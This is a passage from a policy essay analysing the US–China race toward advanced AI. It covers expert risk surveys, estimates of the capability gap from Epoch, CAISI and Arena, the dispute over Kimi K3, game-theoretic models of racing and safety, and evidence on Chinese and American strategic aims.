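A stolen model is also less useful to a country with few chips to run it on. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If AI systems do the research, a country with seven times as many chips can run far more of them, even if both countries have the same model.

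Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that the leaders in advanced chip-making machines and stealth aircraft have stayed ahead for decades. They attribute these long leads to the factories, capital and manufacturing know-how that those technologies require, whereas AI advances spread through papers, products and staff who change jobs. They think self-improving AI might be an exception, but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure, because better algorithms might keep producing large gains without more data or chips.

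More than one company is automating research. The technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol trained a smaller model, Luna, with little human direction. If rivals speed up together, a leader gains less time than if it speeds up alone. The evidence so far therefore favours leakage, but it comes from a period when people did most of the research and companies sold access to models close to their best.

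### Could the leader dominate a nuclear power?

Even a lasting lead in AI may not bring military dominance quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and concluded that states are unlikely to turn AI advances into dominance that fast. An army needs large numbers of weapons as well as good designs. If a rival is six months behind in AI and the leader needs two years to build a new drone force, the rival will reach the leader's current level of AI long before the force is ready. Very capable robots could shorten those two years, but robotics has advanced more slowly than other kinds of AI.

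In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon makes a stronger objection. A country can be far weaker than its enemies and still be dangerous to invade if it can destroy some of their cities. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. AGI would overcome this deterrent only if it made possible either a strike that destroyed all the other side's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence.

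Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at about the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. The target could add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks or hide nuclear devices in the attacker's own country, where a missile shield couldn't stop them. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize less vital territory, which would be a valuable prize but much smaller than world domination. China, for example, might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

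Fearon may underestimate superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no country could safely trust even its own leaders with it, so racing to build it would make little sense. This is a good reason to fear the prize, but it doesn't remove the incentive to race, because a government might distrust its own future leaders and still prefer them to its rival's.

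A rival might also attack the front-runner's data centres before the race ends, as Katzke and Futerman argued. Rendall and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this: political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research would be extraordinarily dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and political leaders might take that risk again if they could see an intelligence explosion under way.

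Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race driven by hopes of a lasting advantage would itself be a serious security risk. The risk exists even if the advantage is an illusion, because a frightened rival acts on what it believes.

Arbel and Tokson add that the only way to win a military race for good is to conquer the loser, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. A state unwilling to do any of these would gain less from a "decisive" lead than the word suggests, but it might still fear coming second to a state that was willing.

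### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Some were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5 percent. Others were asked for the probability of the same outcome resulting from a human inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10 percent, even though this is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance.

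The doubling suggests that many respondents did not have a settled estimate. The researchers who answered may also differ from those who ignored the invitation, and knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert in predicting what societies will do with it. Rendall and colleagues also cite the finding that 40 percent of respondents saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. More than half, they add, saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. All these answers predate the recent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

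Some company leaders have given higher numbers. In 2025, Amodei said he saw a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent. Amodei's phrase could include disasters short of extinction, so his figure isn't directly comparable with Musk's or the survey's. These leaders may also have reasons to sound worried, since warning that a technology is dangerous suggests that it is powerful, which attracts investors. But such warnings can also bring regulation, so it's hard to say in which direction self-interest biases them.

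Other leaders compare the risks without giving odds, so we can't tell how likely they think a catastrophe is. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making AI do what people intend. Hegseth could believe that the danger is small, or that it is large but losing would be worse. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

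### How much of the danger comes from speed?

Surveys usually measure beliefs about the total risk from AI, but if the alternative to racing is going slower, the decision to race depends only on the risk that haste adds. The total matters only if the alternative is not building the technology at all. Suppose two people both put the risk of catastrophe in a race at 20 percent. One thinks careful development would reduce it to 18 percent, and the other thinks it would reduce it to 2 percent. They would give the same answer to a survey, but the second thinks racing adds nine times as much risk as the first does.

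One reason to think speed adds a lot of danger is that it gives researchers less time to study models at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. If a race makes AI development twice as fast, they have half as long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that companies under pressure move people and AI systems from safety research into making models more capable. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also much less useful in a race, because finding a problem helps only if someone is willing to stop.

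Some of the dangers have little to do with technical safety. AI that obeys its owners could still help one of them seize power, or lead a frightened rival to start a war. Preventing either takes laws, treaties and public debate, none of which speeds up much when models improve. Companies in a race also have reasons to keep their work secret, which leaves the public less able to judge it.

People who think haste adds little danger point out that safety researchers learn most from powerful models, which they can study and use as research assistants. If safety research depends mainly on better models, slowing model development would delay safety research too. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that speed could even make the world safer. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals can do and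 may miscalculate, and that a faster, more transparent race would shorten it. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that competition is already making companies cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being transparent as well as fast, and rivals have reasons to hide what they are doing.

Anthropic's position is closer to Brundage's. In June 2026, as The Decoder reported, it said the world would benefit from having the option to slow down so that alignment research and social institutions could keep up. Anthropic was especially unsure whether anyone could solve the alignment problem if AI began improving itself without people. Rare faults could then become more frequent and less understood with each generation.

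OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed tying the pace of AI development to understanding. As Jared Kaplan (2026) describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each lab would adopt common capability limits and would not cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the effort but saw drawbacks in the main measure, which records how well a model predicts text before later training makes it more capable. The proposal treats progress as dangerous when it outpaces understanding. If understanding kept up, a fast developer would not have to wait long, and speed would add little risk.

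Neither side has good measurements. An accident caused by haste would support Brundage's view, but a fast release that causes no harm is only weak evidence against it, because the worst dangers would come from more capable models. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

### Which beliefs produce which game?

The model by Abraham and colleagues can show how much these disagreements matter. Suppose, as before, that a country that races alone gains 0.2 times the difference in value between first and second place, and that each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Each percentage point that haste adds to the danger then lowers a country's expected payoff by 1. The table shows the game for several beliefs about the prize and the danger.

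| How much better first place is than second | Haste adds 1 point of danger | Haste adds 5 points | Haste adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stag hunt | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| 8 | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| 40 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

The rows near the top fit the view that leads don't last and nuclear deterrents survive, while those near the bottom fit the expectation of an intelligence explosion that overwhelms every defence. The choice of column depends on whether safety work can keep up with faster development. Informed people disagree about all of this, so two governments could study the same evidence carefully and conclude that they are playing different games.

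But the prize and the danger are linked. Rapid self-improvement would make a lead more likely to last and leave less time to find out whether the AI was safe. Katzke and Futerman made a similar point about decisive advantage, and the evidence from METR makes it more pressing. A person who becomes convinced that AI will soon improve itself should therefore usually raise their estimates of both the prize and the danger, which means moving down and to the right in the table. Moving from a prize of 8 with 1 point of added danger to a prize of 40 with 10 points would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

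That result depends on the numbers. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 50 instead of 100, a prize of 40 with 10 points of added danger would still create a prisoner's dilemma. If rushing added only a tenth of a point of danger, even a prize of 2 would create one, though less would be at stake. But anyone who argues that the United States must race because self-improvement will let the winner dominate the world also has to explain why self-improvement would not make rushing much more dangerous.

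## How close are the competitors?

How much the United States would lose by holding back alone depends largely on how far behind China is. In 2026, informed people's estimates of China's lag ranged from a couple of weeks to eight months. The gap changed during the year, but much of the disagreement arose because people were measuring different things.

### Measurements of the gap with China

The longest record uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. For every day since 2023, Epoch took the best Chinese model so far and calculated how long ago an American model had first surpassed it. The lag peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. The comparison includes models released up to December 2025, and every model that had led the index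 since 2023 was American.

A later Epoch AI analysis, covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. This was nearly a comparison of China with the United States, because Chinese companies made the best open models and American companies made the best closed ones. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 percent of simulated reruns of the data. Under this generous test, the average lag was four months. It rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright.

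The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tests models for the US government. In April it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, on nine benchmarks and found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about level overall with an American model from the previous December. On cyber tasks, such as exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February.

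Others express the gap as a percentage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its figure from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, publishes its own estimate of the performance gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg's June estimate, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a newer one in October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

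| Period | Source | Comparison | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | Epoch AI | Best models on many benchmarks | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open and closed models | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | Votes on Arena | 39 points, or "2.7%" |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly on non-public tests | About 8 months |
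| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, partly on non-public tests | About 6 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Performance | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Performance | About 3% |

Most of these series show China catching up. China Daily, a state newspaper, also quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who thinks China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it.

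### Why the figures disagree

Stanford HAI concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", but a percentage of an Arena score means little, because the scale has no natural zero. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model had 1,464, a gap of 39 points, or 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's score. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage gap to 1.6 percent, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4 percent, even though the models would be no different.

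Only the difference in points has a meaning. On a scale of this kind, a lead of D points means that users prefer the leader's answer with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

which is about 56 percent when D is 39. Users would thus prefer the Chinese model's answer 44 percent of the time. This is a small gap in how much people like the answers, but people asking everyday questions may not notice differences that would matter in research or hacking.

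A percentage gap in benchmark scores has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's April evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on problems from a school mathematics competition. On PortBench, a non-public test in which models rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Averaging many easy tests would make the two models look almost equal.

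CAISI avoids this by estimating each task's difficulty along with each model's ability. It rated GPT-5.5 460 points above V4 Pro, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

Developers can also prepare their models for public tests. By DeepSeek's own published results, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it eight months behind. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the race, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, which limited how far it could favour American models. Epoch likewise warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Lags estimated only from public tests are therefore probably too short.

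Even the same scores can give two different lags, depending on the starting date. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, slightly above GPT-5's 150. Measured from GPT-5's release in August 2025, K2.6 looks more than eight months behind. But American companies did not clearly surpass K2.6's level until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, which makes the lag five months. CAISI measured V4 Pro's lag from GPT-5's release, while Epoch measures from the last day on which the Chinese model would still have matched the frontier.

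None of these figures includes unreleased models. Epoch thinks its estimate of the gap between open and closed models is therefore too low, since leading closed labs sometimes withhold their best models for safety or commercial reasons. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but outsiders can't compare them with those of the leading closed labs.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

These differences mattered most in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Until then, American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

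Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* reports that K3 trailed only Fable 5 and Sol on a broader ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It also cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that China had caught up. A lag of weeks is possible by Epoch's way of counting. Fable 5 came out in June, and if it was the first American model to beat K3, then K3 would have been at the frontier had it come out two to six weeks earlier.

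Sceptics thought the rankings overstated K3's ability. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind and guessed six. Moonshot had run its benchmarks at maximum effort, letting K3 generate much more text per task than Fable or Sol usually do, and thezvi expected it to do worse in practical use. Max Weinbach, an analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, called K3 a good model but thought Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, was still better and more reliable about facts.

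The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI then tested K3's cyber abilities and reported the results in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, which was released a month before K3. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the best American models did so in six or seven. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, the best American models gained full control of the target about 20 times, while K3 never did.

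The two institutes tested only cyber skills and called their results preliminary. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that the results fit an earlier UK AISI estimate, which put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The evidence suggests that K3 was close to the frontier at some popular tasks, such as web design, and several months behind at harder ones. The first gap matters to someone worried about losing customers, and the second to someone worried about cyber attacks.

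### How long would China take to catch up?

Each of these lags measures how long ago American models were about as good as Chinese models are now. A government considering a pause needs to know how soon Chinese companies would reach the current American level, and whether they would then go beyond it. If China is seven months behind and matches the recent American pace, it will reach that level in seven months. At half that pace, it will take 14 months.

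China's pace may depend partly on American work. In September, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also credited them with using computing power efficiently. If American companies paused, Chinese companies could keep training on American models until they caught up, but would then have nothing better to copy. The Tsinghua computer scientist Tang Jie told China Daily that China still needs more breakthroughs of its own, beyond improvements to existing approaches. A short lag is therefore weak evidence that China would soon overtake the US if American companies paused.

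America's roughly sevenfold advantage in computing power matters more for future models than for current ones, because chips limit how many experiments a company can run. Investment takes even longer to improve models, because a company first has to buy chips and hire staff. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but CAISI noted that investors valued it at about $65 billion by July 2026, so a company with low sales may still have access to capital.

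In late November 2026, new American restrictions on chips and distillation led some observers to expect the gap to widen. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Even if that forecast came true, the gap would only return to roughly where CAISI had put it in April.

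The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when progress speeds up. In July, thezvi wrote that the lag had shortened but that the "months are denser now".

### The gaps between American companies

An American company's closest rivals are other American companies. On Arena in March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another, according to Stanford HAI. By the formula above, users would prefer the top-ranked company's answers to the fourth-ranked company's only about 53 percent of the time. In the previous year's report, the gap between first and fourth was about 97 points, which corresponds to 64 percent.

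The scores that Epoch AI had collected by late May 2026 show a similar picture, with a clearer drop to the best Chinese model.

| Company | Best model | Score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

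The ranges overlap so much that the order of the American companies is uncertain, and the leader changes quickly. By central score, OpenAI led in early February, Google passed it on 19 February, and OpenAI retook the lead on 5 March.

An American company that paused for three months would therefore probably fall behind several domestic rivals before a Chinese company caught up with it. This weakens the claim that competition from China prevents a single American company from slowing down. The US government could restrain all the American companies at once, and the country would then have months to spare, compared with only weeks for a company acting alone.

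### What a small lead does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) shows how a small lead can make a race more dangerous. In its model, each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

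Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower will not try to overtake as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is larger than *e*. When *e* is 1, a lead of 0.25 gives a 75 percent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.75 gives a 25 percent chance. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead.

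Adding teams raises the risk of disaster, partly because the two most capable teams are then likely to be closer together. With μ and *e* both at 1 and all capabilities known, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. By this reasoning, four American companies with almost equal models are in a more dangerous race than two countries several months apart.

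The model measures a lead by how much safety work the leader can do without losing it, so applying the model to AI requires knowing how long safety work takes. If making a new model safe took three months, a country with a six-month lead could do all of it and still finish first. If it took two years, a lead of four to eight months would cover only a sixth to a third of the work. People who agree exactly about how far behind China is can therefore still disagree about whether the United States has time to make its models safe and stay ahead.

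### Does it help to know the gap?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information can increase the danger. They compared teams that know no team's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, the winner's safety level in these cases is μ/(2*e*), *c*/(1 + *e*) and Δ/*e* respectively, each capped at 1. The table shows the resulting average chance of disaster.

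| μ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row, teams that know nothing choose full safety, because capability varies so much that cutting corners is unlikely to decide the race. Information cannot make them any safer, but they cut corners if they learn that they are nearly level.

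AI companies test their own models constantly, so the column in which teams know nothing doesn't describe them. They are choosing between the other two columns. Learning the rival's capability raises the average risk from 33 to 42 percent in the top row but lowers it from 56 to 42 percent in the bottom row. It lowers the risk there because a team that knows only its own capability has to guard against a rival just behind it, even though there often isn't one.

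Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study this trade-off in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Rivals can take fewer risks if they discover that they are far apart, but have a reason to take more if they discover that they are close. The early Cold War offers rough parallels. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 sped up the race, and the satellite photographs of 1961 removed one reason to hurry.

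In the same model, a leader that underestimates its lead takes more risk than it needs to win. Suppose that *e* is 1 and the true lead is 0.6. A well-informed leader would accept a 40 percent chance of disaster. A leader that thinks its lead is only 0.2 will choose a safety level of 0.2 and accept an 80 percent chance, even though it would have won with the safer choice. An American official who believed in July 2026 that the lead was down to two weeks, when it was really five months, might have made this mistake. In that case, better measurements would have made the race safer.

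If the true lead is 0.2 but the leader thinks it is 0.6, the leader will choose a safety level of 0.6, and a follower that sees the mistake can win with a level just under 0.4. The chance of disaster is then about 60 percent. If someone corrected the leader, it would lower its safety level to 0.2 and win. That would serve the leader's aims but raise the chance of disaster to 80 percent. If the American lead really is only a few weeks, publishing that fact could similarly make disaster more likely, unless the two countries also became less afraid of losing to each other or found a way to enforce restraint.

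## Is China racing towards the same goal as the United States?

A country a few months behind the frontier may be trying to overtake the leader, or it may mainly want useful AI for its factories and hospitals and care little who builds the most capable model. Its models could look the same in either case. American analysts misjudged Soviet missiles partly because they assumed that the Soviet Union would build whatever it could.

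In the sense used here, China is racing only if its leaders want AGI or superintelligence and would sacrifice safety to get there before the United States.

The answers affect the payoffs. In the earlier example from the model by Abraham and colleagues, coming first was worth 8 more than coming second, so a country gained 1.6 by racing alone. Suppose China valued first place at only 1 more than second, because it mostly wants to use AI and could do so with technology developed elsewhere. It would then gain only 0.2 by racing alone, and would prefer mutual restraint if the added danger outweighed that gain. If the United States raced, China would still gain 0.2 by racing too, but might decide against it because of the expense. An American government that assumed China valued first place as highly as it did would wrongly conclude that China was determined to race.

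### What Beijing has written and done

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the idea of the United States and China racing to AGI for a decisive strategic advantage distorts reality and could bring about the race it describes. Much of the evidence for his view appears in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article based largely on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. The two works are therefore not independent.

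China's most comprehensive plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to get industries to adopt AI, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The government's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the *People's Daily*, a state newspaper. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions AGI, but only as something for which China will "explore development paths". Even this may be less ambitious than it sounds in English, because the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

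These documents are good evidence of what the government wants officials and companies to work on, but weaker evidence that it has no other plans, because a government with a secret AGI programme would probably leave it out of them. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing is racing. If 80 percent of racing governments would publish a plan that doesn't mention AGI, and 95 percent of other governments would, reading such a plan should lower the observer's estimate only to about 27 percent.

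The absence of something a racing government would need is stronger evidence that it isn't racing than an omission from its plans. According to Transformer, a serious state-led effort to build AGI would have to centralise computing power, and Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. Suppose, using invented figures, that only 20 percent of racing governments would have left computing power scattered by now, compared with 90 percent of others. An observer who had put the chance that China is racing at 30 percent would then lower it to about 9 percent.

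However, this evidence is relevant only to a race led by the state. The US government has not pooled its companies' computing power either, yet those companies are competing fiercely to develop the most advanced AI.

Beijing has also limited its own companies' access to advanced chips. The United States began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying them. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written in 2026, Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s there. A government trying to reach AGI as fast as possible would presumably want every advanced chip it could get, whereas one that expected a long contest might accept a slower start in order to build a chip industry that Washington could not cut off.

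Chinese companies also spend much less. Zhipu (Z.ai) has raised about $2 billion, including money from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, Chinese labs spend less partly because they can't afford more, and their spending could rise quickly if chips became plentiful.

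### What Chinese companies want

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence and said the company would add to the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) it already planned to spend on AI infrastructure. The existing plan alone is far more than Zhipu has raised, so comparing Zhipu with OpenAI understates the Chinese effort.

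Chinese companies also released strong models in 2026, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. But ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 from third to ninth on one index by mid-September. These releases are evidence of the companies' ability but little evidence of their aims, because a company that wants to sell AI to banks and factories also needs the best model it can afford to build.

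The companies' business models are consistent with commercial motives. Graylin reports that Z.ai earns over 60 percent of its revenue by installing AI on business customers' premises, and that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, earns roughly 70 percent from selling access to its models abroad. He says the companies are too busy competing with one another to coordinate against the United States. He adds that before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, the Chinese government knew as little about its innovations as the American government did.

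Many of these companies also publish their models' weights for free. According to Graylin, Alibaba did so to attract customers to its cloud services and DeepSeek to attract researchers. A government that expected the first AGI to bring dominance would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best models. But a follower has less to lose by sharing than a leader does, so the sharing might stop if China took the lead.

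Some Chinese scientists want AGI but doubt that the American approach of building ever larger language models will be enough to reach it. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think that AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. If Beijing followed their advice, it could pursue AGI through robotics and show few of the signs that Americans look for.

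The companies' aims matter even if the government does not share them. If American companies paused, Alibaba and DeepSeek would probably continue, whatever the Five-Year Plan contained, unless the government stopped them. It has the means to do so, as officials review models before public release, and Graylin calls China's AI industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world. Whether China would match an American pause therefore depends more on whether the government would restrain the companies than on what the companies want.

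### Could Beijing change its mind?

Even if China is not racing now, it could start. Graylin accepts that the state can direct the companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake, and notes that the state recently pushed leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

China might also have good reason to start racing. In *The Great AI Game*, written for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) contends that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. He thinks the best models, the most computing power and the most talent are key to winning a struggle for global hegemony. This is a claim about the actual payoffs, and Chinese leaders may not believe it. But if Späth is right, they would have a strong reason to race as soon as they believed it, and clear evidence of AI improving itself in American labs might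 persuade them.

If China changed course, its government could order companies to hand over computing time within weeks, and could keep the order secret. Building more data centres and chip factories would take years, so China would start with a serious handicap in computing power. The United States would probably have some warning of a full mobilisation, but perhaps not of a smaller project that used existing chips.

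China could be hiding an AGI programme, as the Soviet Union hid its germ weapons programme. An AGI programme would be harder to hide because it would need far more electricity and equipment than a germ laboratory, although a single training run could pass for ordinary work in a commercial data centre. That China could hide a programme is a reason to keep looking, but it is not evidence that China is racing. If observers treated a lack of evidence as proof of concealment, China could do nothing to reassure them.

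### What does Washington want?

Graylin describes the two countries as players in a stag hunt, in which the United States is hunting a stag, superintelligence, while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI to use. He recommends that both begin with hares and go after the stag together once they know how to manage the risks. The analogy is strained, because a hunter cannot catch a stag alone but one country might well build superintelligence alone. For the analogy to hold, the stag would have to be superintelligence that is safe for everyone, which may take cooperation.

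It is also unclear whether Washington as a whole is racing towards AGI. Under President Biden, many policymakers came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. They restricted China's access to chips partly for that reason. Under President Trump, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened with the claim that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. But it sought this dominance largely by getting other countries to adopt American technology. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

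These two ideas of winning imply opposite policies on chips. Selling advanced chips to China helps the main rival if the prize is AGI, but refusing to sell them gives customers away if the prize is market share. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. A country that comes second in a contest for market share loses sales and influence, while one that comes second to a hostile superintelligence could lose everything. A country competing for market share therefore needs much less trust in its rival before it can safely hold back.

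In autumn 2026, American aims were still unclear from public evidence. Trump had begun to call AI "super intelligence", and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported new American restrictions on AI chips in November. Both changes fit a contest for the frontier better than Sacks's contest for customers. But Trump may use the term without expecting what researchers mean by superintelligence, and a government might restrict chips because it fears Chinese hackers or weapons, without thinking about AGI. A Chinese analyst inferring American aims from public statements would face much the same difficulty as an American analyst reading the Five-Year Plan.

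### How Chinese observers read American statements

The American scholar Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that one Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one second-hand remark, but it describes a plausible way for one side's language to weaken, perhaps unintentionally, the other side's supporters of restraint.

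American offers to talk have also met with suspicion. Asia Times (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. China Daily's November editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), argued that American limits on technology exports contradicted American calls for cooperation on AI. The editorial still favoured dialogue, as did Fudan University (2026), whose commentary on the May summit in Beijing called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

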